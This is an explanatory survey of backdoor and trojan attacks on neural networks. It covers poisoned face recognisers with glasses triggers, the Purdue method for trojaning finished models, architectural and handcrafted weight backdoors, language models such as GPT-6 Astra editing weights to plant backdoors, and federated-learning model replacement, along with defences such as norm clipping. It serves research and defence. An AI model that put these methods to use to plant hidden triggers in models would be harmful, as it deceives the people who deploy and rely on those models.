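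Chen and colleagues tried two checks on the data. Counting the images per person didn't help because the counts already varied so widely. Discarding the 5% of images whose pixels were farthest from the average of the whole training set removed none of the poisoned ones. That is a weak test because a stranger's face is still a normal face. They didn't try the more natural check of comparing each photograph with others under the same name.

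### Real glasses in front of a camera

To test the attack physically, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, in real sunglasses and in reading glasses. They held out one friend at a time. The poisoned set contained the 20 photographs of the other four friends in the same glasses, plus up to 180 images with the glasses pasted in digitally. They found that the attack needed both the real photographs and the digitally edited images.

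With the sunglasses, the attack on DeepID reached a 100% success rate for two of the five friends using 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, with 80 images guaranteeing a success rate of only 20% or more across all five friends. Each rate is based on five photographs, so 20% means one worked. One may be enough for an attacker who can try several angles. But five friends and two pairs of glasses are too few to show how often the attack would work in general.

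Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) called these results mixed and ran a larger study, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. Ten volunteers posed with seven objects, including sunglasses, stickers, a bandana and earrings. When a quarter of the training set was poisoned, six of the seven objects triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time on one common network, and the earrings did so 69% of the time.

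A quarter is more than two thousand times the poison rate Chen and colleagues used, but the two studies used similar numbers of poisoned photographs. This training set had only about 430 clean photographs, so a quarter of the total comes to roughly 140 poisoned ones.

The earrings failed because they were outside the middle of the face, which face recognisers mostly rely on. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the sunglasses off the face, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 81%. They also found that a network trained only on pasted-in sunglasses responded to real ones, so an attacker would not need to photograph accomplices wearing them.

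### When the trigger looks different from the one in training

A person who wears a trigger can't control exactly how it appears in the picture. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured how much this matters. They didn't have the glasses networks, so they used a face recogniser that the Purdue group had backdoored and published. Its trigger is a coloured square at a fixed place in the image. They altered the square before adding it to 2,622 photographs. The unaltered square had a success rate of 89%.

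Moving the square or covering part of it weakened the attack most. Shrinking it weakened the attack more than enlarging it did, and changing its sharpness made almost no difference. A square with more contrast or one closer to the centre of the picture worked better than the original. So did a more opaque square, much as a higher α at test time did for Chen and colleagues. Changes too small to see never brought the success rate below 50%.

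Misplacement should be less of a problem for glasses than for a square held up by hand, because glasses always sit over the eyes and the software aligns the faces. Partial covering by hair or a turned head is a problem for both.

Pasquini and Böhme also printed the square and had eight volunteers hold it next to their faces in front of a webcam. It worked about as often as the digital version, but the network's confidence was usually lower. They counted a photograph as a success if the target was the network's top prediction. With a confidence threshold like the 0.85 that Chen and colleagues used, some of those successes might have been classed as "not sure".

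Their data also show that a measured success rate can overstate the trigger's effect. In some photographs the face was too small to overlap with the square, and even the network without a backdoor recognised only 54% of those. The backdoored network gave the target label to 32% of them without the trigger, so a good part of the measured success in that group had nothing to do with it.

### Recognisers without a fixed list of people

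The networks in Chen and colleagues' experiments classify each face as one of the 1,283 people in their training data. An office that used one would have to retrain it for every new employee. Modern systems instead use a network to turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which they compare with the embedding stored when the person enrolled. The senior employee doesn't need to be in the training data, so the attacker may have no label to target.

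Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for a fixed list of people work poorly on open-set systems. They instead planted backdoors with a special loss function, which requires the attacker to control the training. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, then planted backdoors using only poisoned data. Their attack needs an accomplice, who enrols while wearing the trigger. Afterwards, anyone wearing the same trigger matches the accomplice's record.

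On one network, a poison rate of 0.05% still gave a success rate above 99%, while 0.01% gave less than 5%. Le Roux and colleagues think the network forgets the trigger between the batches that contain it. Each training batch held 1,024 images, so at the lower rate only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image. Chen and colleagues succeeded at a rate of about 0.01% with a different kind of network. Le Roux and colleagues recommend large training sets with many people and a cap on the number of photographs of each, to keep attackers below the poison rate they need.

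Besides the recogniser, a complete system also has a network that finds the face in the picture and another that checks that it belongs to a live person rather than a printed photograph. Le Roux and colleagues put a backdoor into this liveness check, using the glasses trigger from 2017. On its own, the backdoored check accepted every fake face with the glasses. In a full system the attack succeeded 52.5% of the time, because the face finder had to detect the face (97.0%), the liveness check had to pass it (86.6%) and the recogniser had to match it with the accomplice (62.5%).

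They also trained a recogniser to respond to a beige sticky note held in the hand. With digital images, the success rate was 100%. With ten real people in front of a camera, it was about 70% when the two photographs were taken on the same day and about 20% when they were taken on different days. Le Roux and colleagues attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

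## How a finished model was trojaned without its training data

An attacker who obtains a model only after training cannot poison its training data. Liu and colleagues at Purdue University imagined such an attacker downloading a company's published self-driving network, altering it so that the vehicle makes a U-turn whenever a special sign appears by the road, and uploading the altered version. The attacker has the whole model, including its weights, but none of its training images, because developers who publish a model often withhold the data for privacy or copyright reasons.

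An attacker could stamp a trigger on some new images and continue training a finished model on them, but without the original data, nothing would keep the model accurate on its original task. Liu and colleagues instead computed both the trigger and a substitute training set from the model itself. They call the result a "trojaned" model, which here means the same as "backdoored".

### The three phases of the attack

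Their main example is VGG-Face, one of the two networks that Chen and colleagues attacked, in a version that knows 2,622 people.

The attacker first computes the trigger. They choose a mask, which fixes the trigger's shape and place in the picture, for instance a square or the outline of the Apple logo. They also choose a neuron in one of the network's internal layers, taking the one whose incoming weights have the largest total size, because its value is the easiest to influence. Then they run a procedure much like training, except that it adjusts pixels and leaves the weights alone. The pixels inside the mask start at random values and all others at zero. At each step the program computes

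cost = (v − f(x))²

new x = x − r · M · (gradient of the cost with respect to x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the neuron's value, v is the high value the attacker wants the neuron to reach, and r is the step size. M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, so only the trigger's pixels change. In one run, this raised the chosen neuron's value from 0 to 107.06.

The second phase produces stand-ins for the missing training data. For each of the 2,622 people, the attacker starts from an average of many faces in an unrelated public collection and adjusts the pixels until the network's output for that person is close to 1. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person. It also tends to be speckled, and the network might learn the speckle as a facial feature, so the attacker smooths out sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In one comparison, smoothing raised the final network's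 clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%.

In the third phase, the attacker puts each stand-in into the new training set twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. This strengthens the connection from that neuron to the target label and weakens other connections to the same label, so that the network doesn't wrongly give ordinary faces that label. The layout of the network stays the same.

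### Why the attacker can't simply pick a trigger

The attackers in BadNets and in the sunglasses experiment chose whatever trigger they liked. Liu and colleagues also wanted to choose their trigger, since a real company logo would look less suspicious than a computed patch of colours. They looked for neurons that responded to a given logo and increased the weights from those neurons to the output. The resulting network correctly classified only 65% of clean faces and gave the target label to 64% of stamped ones, even though this version of the attack used part of the real training data.

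"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" explains that an arbitrary logo changes many neurons slightly and none strongly. Retraining would have to enlarge many weights to turn those small changes into a different answer, and the same weights help to recognise faces. A computed trigger strongly affects one neuron, so retraining can leave most of the network's behaviour unchanged. BadNets probably didn't need a computed trigger because it trained every layer on real images, so neurons that detect the trigger could form during training.

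The choice of neuron matters as well. When Liu and colleagues picked one at random, no pattern inside the mask could move its value from 0. The attack then succeeded 47.4% of the time on people the network was trained to recognize, and clean accuracy was 57.3%. With the well-connected neuron, the attack succeeded 91.6% of the time and clean accuracy was 71.7%.

Liu and colleagues also tried skipping the internal neuron and computing a trigger that directly raises the output for the target person. The trigger raised that output to 0.987, but when they put it on faces from the network's own dataset, only 18.7% of them got the target label, compared with 100% for a trigger computed from an internal neuron. Retraining changes only the layers after the chosen neuron, and there are none after the output. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases, the same as for the original network, so the output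 version seems to have left the network unchanged and relied on the trigger alone, much like an adversarial example. The program had computed that trigger on an otherwise blank image, but in a real photograph the rest of the face is strong evidence for somebody else.

The best layer to attack is usually in the middle of the network. A neuron close to the input responds to only a small part of the picture, and so to only part of the trigger. A layer close to the output has too few weights after it to retrain.

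Two earlier attempts had done without the stand-in images:

- Incremental learning, a way of adding to what a network can do while changing its weights only a little. Liu and colleagues stamped the trigger on faces from another public collection and continued training on those. The network then gave the target label to 99% of stamped strangers but only 36% of stamped people it already knew. The small changes couldn't outweigh what it had learned about them.
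- Extrapolation. Assuming they had some of the real training data, they trained networks on larger and larger portions of it and fitted curves to the weights, to predict what the full dataset would have produced. The most balanced result was 64% clean accuracy and a 68% success rate.

### Results on five networks

The table gives results for four of the five networks, in percent. "Known data" comes from the model's own dataset, and "outside data" comes from similar public collections.

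| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success, known data | Success, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a face | Apple-logo shape | 78.0 | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Recognising a spoken number | Short noise | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Estimating age from a face | Small patch | 55.8 | 55.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging a sentence positive or negative | Five words | 79.0 | 75.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

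The fifth network steers a car in a simulator. Liu and colleagues trained it to turn slightly right when a billboard, the trigger, came into view, and the car ended up off the road. The network outputs a steering value between −1 and 1 instead of a label, so there is no success rate. The attack left its error at 0.018 when the billboard was absent but raised it to 0.393 when the billboard was in view.

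The paper's overview describes the face trigger as 70% transparent, but its detailed results give a success rate of 36.2% at that transparency. The 95.5% success rate is for the Apple-logo shape, which was probably 30% transparent, because the square in the same comparison has exactly the same figures as the 30% run.

The 90.8% success rate on sentences overstates the trigger's effect because there are only two labels and the rate includes sentences that were already positive. If half were already positive and stayed positive with the trigger, then the trigger turned about 82% of the negative sentences positive. With a one-word trigger, the reported rate was 75.3%, which by the same calculation means that only about half of the negative sentences turned positive.

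### Size, transparency and success

Liu and colleagues varied the trigger on the face network. Size is the trigger's share of the picture, and the figures are again percentages.

| Trigger size | Transparency | Clean accuracy | Success, known people | Success, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 55.2 | 71.5 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 72.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 78.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 30 | 71.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
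| 7 | 50 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 98.7 |
| 7 | 70 | 71.8 | 36.2 | 91.0 |

A larger trigger improved both the attack's success rate and clean accuracy. Its only drawback for the attacker was that people could see it more easily. Making the trigger more transparent hardly affected clean accuracy but greatly reduced the success rate on people the network had been trained to recognize.

Strangers were much easier to misidentify. The original network has no correct name for a stranger and outputs one with low confidence, so the trigger can easily change the result. An intruder trying to pass as an employee would be a stranger to the network, and even the faintest trigger worked on strangers nine times out of ten. Getting the network to misidentify one employee as another would be harder.

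The trigger's shape also affected the success rate. A watermark spread over the whole picture succeeded on only 59.1% of known people. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the network's pooling layers, which keep only the strongest value in each small region and so lose much of a thinly spread pattern.

### How long the attack takes

Liu and colleagues write that they can trojan a very complex model "within a single day", but the times in their own table add up to about 3.6 days for the face network: 12.7 minutes for computing the trigger, 5,000 for generating the stand-in images and 218 for retraining. The group's conference slides correctly give "several days" for this network, on a laptop without a graphics processor.

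The claim holds for the other four networks, which took from about 1.75 hours to 7 hours in total. The face network took so long because it needed stand-ins for 2,622 people, at just under two minutes each. An attacker could split that work among several computers. Even three and a half days on a laptop is short compared with the weeks or months that Liu and colleagues say it takes to train such a network from scratch.

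### Retraining, blurring and a better score

A trojaned model can still be vulnerable to its trigger after a user retrains it for a new task. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the trojaned age network to recognise gender. It classified 76.2% of clean faces correctly, against 76.7% for a network that started from the clean age model. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 56.0%, little better than guessing between two genders, while the other network still reached 74.8%. But the target label, an age range, no longer existed, so the attacker could cause errors without choosing them, as with the Swedish road signs in BadNets.

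They also tested whether users could disable the trigger by blurring every picture slightly. To discourage this defence, they added blurred images with wrong labels to the retraining set, so that blurring would lower clean accuracy too. Their figures don't support their conclusion that clean accuracy and attack success fall by similar amounts. Blurring over a window of 5 × 5 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, from 68.95% to 65.4%, and attack success on known people by 23.6 points, from 86.2% to 62.65%. Many users would accept that trade. However, blurring would not have kept out strangers, for whom the success rate was still 100%.

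An attacker also needs people to download the altered model. Liu and colleagues included the public benchmark data in the retraining and produced a trojaned face network that scored 79.6% on that benchmark, 1.6 points more than the original. They admit that the gain came only from training on the test data, but a user who compares models by score would prefer the trojaned one. Success on known people dropped to 67.2%.

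### TrojanNet: a detector attached to the side

The Purdue attack still has to retrain part of the model, which takes time and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) instead leave all the weights of the victim's model unchanged and attach a second network, called TrojanNet, with four layers of eight neurons each.

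TrojanNet looks at a single patch of 4 × 4 pixels. Its triggers are patterns with 5 dark and 11 bright pixels, like a tiny QR code, and there are 4,368 of them. Tang and colleagues train it to recognise each pattern and to output zeros for anything else, including random patches of ordinary photographs. They do this once, without any data from the victim, and can then attach the module to almost any classifier. A final layer merges the two outputs:

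combined output = softmax( (0.7 · t + 0.3 · y) / 0.1 )

Here t is TrojanNet's output, y is the original model's, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. On a clean image t is all zeros, so the original model's top class stays on top. When a trigger is present, t is 1 for the target class, which then scores at least 0.7, while any other class can score at most 0.3.

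Attaching the module takes a few seconds. Tang and colleagues gave each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, its own trigger. All of the triggers worked every time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Poisoning doesn't scale nearly as well. When they used the BadNets method to plant backdoors for eight traffic signs at once instead of one, its success rate dropped from 97.4% to 52.3%.

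TrojanNet uses essentially the design that Gu and colleagues had ruled out for BadNets because its extra parts are visible, so it suits an attacker whose victims never inspect the network's architecture. The trigger must also fall exactly on the image patch that the module takes as input, which is hard to do with a physical sticker.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Replacing all the weights would remove the backdoors described so far, or at least their trained parts. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built one that survives this. The attacker needs no control over the data or the final weights, and only has to publish code for a network design that other people copy and train themselves, which is common practice.

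The altered design has an extra connection that carries the original image directly to a layer near the end of the network. A fixed calculation in this connection detects a small checkerboard. It multiplies a response to white pixels by a response to black ones, so the product is large only where both colours occur within the same 3 × 3 area. The connection adds almost nothing to the later layer unless the checkerboard is present, in which case it adds a value large enough to overwhelm everything the network has computed from the image. The calculation has no adjustable weights, so training can't remove it. The later layers could in principle learn to cancel its effect, but only if images triggered it during training, and ordinary images rarely do.

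On CIFAR-10, the altered network correctly classified 80.2% of clean images and 10.0% of images with the checkerboard, the same as guessing among ten classes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then erased all the weights and retrained the same architecture on photographs of twelve celebrities. The checkerboard again reduced accuracy to chance. In one example, the network classified every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith.

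The attacker couldn't have chosen Will Smith as the output, though. The design treats all output classes alike, so which one comes out depends on the weights that the user's training produces. The extra connection is also visible to anyone who reads the code, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design that links the input to the output in this way. That is harder for networks designed by an automatic search, because their wiring is already irregular.

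*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) credits Langford and colleagues with a way to build architectural backdoors of any kind, and adapts these backdoors to language models. Companies that run such models usually process requests from several users together, as a batch. The backdoor breaks the separation between those requests, so one user can read or control the model's output for another.

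### Weights set by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edit the model's existing weights directly, without training it or adding to its architecture. They use between 50 and 250 sample images to see what each change does.

In the fully connected layers, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Set each neuron to zero in turn, and list those that the network can do without.
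2. From that list, pick the neurons whose values differ most between images with and without the trigger.
3. Increase the weights leading into them until the two sets of values hardly overlap.
4. Lower each neuron's added constant so that its value on clean images is close to zero.
5. Increase the weights that lead from these neurons to the target label.

Step 4 protects the backdoor from later fine-tuning, which barely changes the weights of inactive neurons. In the convolutional layers, Hong and colleagues replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, because a filter responds most strongly to a patch that resembles it. They keep the new weights within the range of the old ones so that unusually large values don't reveal the tampering.

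On four datasets, the backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Inserting one took minutes for a small network and about an hour for a large face recogniser. For the deeper networks, however, Hong and colleagues had to adjust the trigger as well as the weights, so the Purdue group's idea of computing the trigger was still useful.

The paper also reports that its method worked with 50 samples, while poisoning CIFAR-10 took at least 1,000. Other researchers have successfully poisoned that dataset with about 50 images, so this advantage is doubtful. More importantly, a poisoner also needs the rest of the training set, while someone who edits weights does not.

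After Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored networks for five rounds on clean data, the attack's success rate was still between 88% and 100%, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that handcrafted backdoors disappeared after a single round. This may be because Hong and colleagues continued with the same task, whereas Bober-Irizar and colleagues moved from German to Belgian road signs, and neurons that were inactive on the old images may have been active on the new ones. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' handcrafted backdoor was also weaker to start with.

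### Language models that edit the weights

Editing weights by hand takes expertise, and a language model has far more weights than a digit classifier. BadEdit, a method from 2024, adapts knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact a language model has learned by altering a small part of its weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that inserting a backdoor is harder than editing a fact, which is a single association, because a trigger has to work in any surrounding text. BadEdit therefore uses several examples of the trigger in different contexts, along with clean examples to protect normal behaviour. It worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but a person still had to choose which layer to edit and work out the formula for the change.

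In November 2026, two groups gave that job to a language model. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a network's weights and a plain-English description of the backdoor. Astra had no example data and could not run the network or compute gradients, but its backdoors had a 100% success rate in all three networks they tried. In a digit classifier, it changed six numbers, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99%. An image classifier took 83,407 changes and lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy. A small language model that sorts news articles took 119,300 changes, or 0.02% of its weights, and lost 0.3 points. The researchers had chosen the triggers in advance, so Astra did not need the computed trigger that the Purdue attack depended on.

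Four other language models also succeeded with the digit classifier, and three of them with the image classifier, though with more damage to clean accuracy. None of the four succeeded with the language model. Wang and colleagues don't have complete records of the attempts, so these results don't show how often a new request to any of the five would work.

One of the four was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose edited language model gave the target label to only 3.45% of triggered articles. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, got much better results from a version of the same model by letting it test its work. It had fewer than 800 labelled reviews and could run the network it was editing, but was not told which layer to change or how. In 18 sessions on three small language models, the backdoors caused positive reviews to be labelled negative 99.2% of the time on average.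 The comparison is rough because the target models and triggers differed from those of Wang and colleagues, but the ability to test and correct edits probably explains much of the improvement. An average session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

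## How one participant can backdoor a jointly trained model

Someone who tampers with a finished model still has to get people to download it, but in federated learning the developer asks strangers to send in changes to the model. Google proposed the method in 2017. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) names Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, and Apple's voice assistant, Siri, as products that use it. With federated learning, Gboard can learn from what people type to suggest the next word, without Google collecting their messages.

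Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some phones at random and sends them the current joint model.
2. Each phone trains that model a little further on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back its update, meaning the change in the weights.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the joint model.

Updates can leak information about the data used to compute them, so some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of an attack.

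The Cornell Tech paper *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2020) pointed out that a participant in federated learning controls more than the insider who slipped photographs into a shared dataset. The insider could choose only the data, but a participant also chooses how to train on it and can send the server any numbers.

### Replacing the average

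Averaging looks like a natural defence, since one bad update among a hundred should hardly matter. The server computes

new G = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here G is the joint model, n is the total number of participants, and Lᵢ is participant i's model after local training. The sum covers only the m participants in the current round. The server's learning rate, η, sets how far each round moves the joint model. If η = n/m, the new joint model is the average of the m local models.

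Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants it to become the new joint model. Putting X on the left and solving for the attacker's own submission, L, gives

L = G + (n/η) · (X − G) − (sum of the honest updates)

The attacker doesn't know the last term. Late in training, however, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the attacker can drop it:

L ≈ G + (n/η) · (X − G)

In other words, the attacker multiplies the change by n/η before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

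In a simple example, one weight is currently 0.50, there are n = 100 participants, ten of them take part in each round, and η = 10. The attacker wants the weight to be 0.80, and the nine honest updates add up to 0.01. If the attacker sends the plain change of 0.30, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.01) = 0.531. If the attacker multiplies the change by n/η = 10 and sends 3.00, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.1 × (3.00 + 0.01) = 0.801. Early in training, the honest updates might add up to −2.00 instead, and sending 3.00 would only raise the weight to 0.60.

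An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the multiplier each round and check whether the backdoor appears. A multiplier that is slightly too small still works fairly well.

### Triggers that occur naturally

The triggers in BadNets were patterns that the attacker had to add to the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly studied semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a feature that an unaltered input can already have. They made an image classifier label green cars as birds, and a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Anyone who photographs a green car or types those words will set off the backdoor, even if the attacker isn't present. An attacker who wants to keep control of the trigger can choose a rarer feature, such as an unusual hat.

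In 2018, the attacker needed real photographs that contained the chosen feature. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) instead uses an image-editing model to add realistic sunglasses to people in existing pictures.

The image experiment divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 participants, with ten in each round. The triggers were green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had such pictures. The test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs that the attacker hadn't trained on, so it doesn't show how the model would treat green cars in general. The word-prediction experiment had 83,293 Reddit users as participants, with 100 in each round. The multiplier was 100 in both experiments.

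A single attacker who scaled its update in one training round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the main task. When the attacker trained on the same poisoned data but didn't scale the update, a single round failed to implant the backdoor.

An attacker who controls several participants can submit updates more often. With 1% of the participants in the image task, model replacement did as well as plain data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, 0.01% of the participants, or about eight users, were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper is inconsistent about how many participants data poisoning would need for the same result, giving 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another. By either figure, scaling reduced the number at least fiftyfold.

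### How long the backdoor lasts

If eight of 83,293 users are attackers and each round selects 100 users, an attacker takes part only about once every 104 rounds. In between, honest participants keep training the model and may overwrite the backdoor.

How long a backdoor survived depended on its trigger. The one triggered by a striped wall lasted better than the one triggered by green cars, probably because green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures. In the word predictor, a backdoor that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" faded relatively fast, but still worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with rarer trigger phrases lasted longer. About 94% of the word predictor's weights represent individual words, and of these a participant changes only the ones for words in their own data, so honest training seldom changes the weights for a rare phrase.

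The image backdoors weakened soon after the attack and then recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had trained the backdoored model in small steps so that it stayed close to the joint model. They think the honest participants' larger steps first moved the joint model away from the backdoored one, and later rounds brought it back to a solution that contained the backdoor.

The timing of an attack also mattered, because honest participants' updates soon erased backdoors inserted in the first rounds, when the model was still changing a lot. In systems like Gboard's, training continues after release, so an attacker has plenty of later chances.

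### Limiting the size of updates

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, so it could not detect even one that is 100 times too large. For servers that can inspect updates, they also trained backdoored models with an extra loss term that penalised anything a detector would flag as unusual.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, replied with a defence that doesn't try to identify the attacker. The server limits the length of every update, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. This is called norm clipping:

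clipped update = update / max(1, length/M)

An update shorter than M goes through unchanged, and a longer one shrinks to length M. In the example with one weight, a limit of 0.10 would cut the attacker's update from 3.00 to 0.10, making the new weight 0.511 instead of 0.801.

Sun and colleagues tested this on digits from 3,383 writers, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. With the limit M set to 3, the attack largely failed even with an attacker in every round, and accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack on its own, but adding a little random noise to the weights helped.

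Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried clipping and noise on their word predictor and found them less effective. The attack still worked when 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also made the predictor noticeably worse. The results may disagree partly because the tasks differ a great deal. Sun and colleagues also let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the specific sevens under attack, so that normal training worked against the backdoor, whereas the green-car experiment kept such examples out of honest participants' data.

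Clipping is also hard to combine with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't measure their size. Participants would have to prove cryptographically that their updates were within the size limit, and in 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do that.

### Rare inputs at the edge of the data

*Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can backdoor a jointly trained model on inputs that honest participants almost never have. It defines an edge-case set as examples whose probability under the normal data is above zero but at most some small number p. The attacker chooses the labels for these examples.

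One set consisted of 245 photos of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled as trucks. CIFAR-10 has many photos of planes, but none in Southwest's colours. Another set contained sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones. As with the printed fours in *Neural Trojans*, the whole input acts as the trigger.

Such a backdoor can get past clipping because it doesn't need a large update. Few honest examples contradict it, so the attacker can build it up slowly over many rounds. In the simplest version, the attacker only poisons their own data and trains normally. In a stronger version, they repeatedly pull their model back to within a fixed distance of the joint model during training, so the final update stays under the limit. They can also scale up the update, as long as the result stays under the limit.

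With one attacker in every tenth round, the stronger versions of the attack defeated all the defences that Wang and colleagues tried, including clipping and noise. The simple version failed against Krum, a rule under which the server uses only the update closest to its neighbours. But Krum also rejected updates from honest participants with unusual data. In one test, an honest participant had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected that participant's updates, and the joint model was bad at recognising WOW planes.

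When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants half of the Southwest pictures, correctly labeled, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well. An edge-case backdoor is designed to affect only rare inputs, but Wang and colleagues worry that those inputs may come mostly from small groups of people, such as those with unfamiliar handwriting or traditional dress.

### How often an attacker really gets a turn

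All these results depend on how often the server picks an attacker. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that some studies assumed an attacker could control 25% of participants, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Their own experiments tested attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their reassuring results don't directly apply to backdoors.

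For Sun and colleagues, a realistic network has ten million phones, of which 100 to 1,000 take part in each round. At 1,000 per round, a given phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, and an attacker would need to control about 1,000 phones for one of them to appear in about one round in ten. Taking part once may be enough if updates aren't clipped. Clipping prevents an attacker's update from being much larger than an honest one, so one attacker among 1,000 participants contributes only about a thousandth of the average. In the Southwest experiment, the attacker was one of ten participants. Small simulations therefore make repeated attacks look easier than they would be on a large network of phones.

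*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks with participants selected at random and 10% of the participants malicious. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Data | Plain averaging | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled | CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| One round, scaled | Handwriting | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed pattern | CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 48.9 |
| Repeated, fixed pattern | Handwriting | 65.2 | 66.9 |
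| Repeated, edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| Repeated, edge-case | Handwriting | 91.6 | 93.8 |

Both sides of the old argument were partly right, because clipping stops the one-round attack almost completely but does little against patient attackers who don't scale their updates. After those attackers stopped, the fixed-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 kept working more than half the time for 127 rounds with clipping, compared with 263 without it. The edge-case backdoor in the handwriting model lasted almost as long with clipping (184 rounds) as without it (198).

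Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested attacks under conditions that were harder for the attacker. Between 1% and 10% of 100 participants were malicious, the server chose ten at random each round, and some devices were slow or lost their connection. Attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became erratic, though several still succeeded often on images and text. On Texas100, a dataset of tables, the edge-case attack kept working while model replacement did poorly. However, the researchers had banned scaling, on the grounds that it visibly hurts accuracy, and model replacement relies heavily on scaling.

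Current systems may be less protected than that ban implies. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms in the same study, only three listed any defence against malicious updates, and only seven offered secure aggregation. Researchers working on defences still take the 2018 attack seriously, and *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat.

The share of participants the attacker controls also matters in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), which tests malicious participants who coordinate their updates when the server picks at least two of them. The server picked 30 of 120 participants each round. It picked at least two malicious ones in about half the rounds when 5% of participants were malicious, and in nearly all rounds when 20% were. The attack's success rate was above 97% at 20%, but at 5% it varied widely with the defence.

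Ordinary training settings can matter as much as a special defence. Lachnit and Karame found that in the published test of A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began, which left honest training less able to overwrite the backdoor. By choosing better settings for the honest participants, with no other defence, Lachnit and Karame shortened the time the backdoor stayed above 50% success by up to 98.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

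## Poisoned examples with correct labels

Participants in federated learning never have to show anyone their training data, but someone who adds images to a shared dataset has to let others see them. Most of the poisoned images described so far have plainly wrong labels. If the target label is "bird", for example, a BadNets-style attack adds stamped photographs of ships and horses labelled "bird".

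Turner and colleagues, at MIT, tested how easily a careful developer could find such images. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean. They used this classifier to rank every image in the poisoned dataset by loss, then inspected those with the highest loss, whose labels seemed least plausible. The top 300 included more than 20 of the poisoned images, whereas 300 random images would include fewer than one on average. The check missed most of the poisoned images, but a developer who saw the same corner pattern on 20 mislabelled photographs could then search the rest of the dataset for it.

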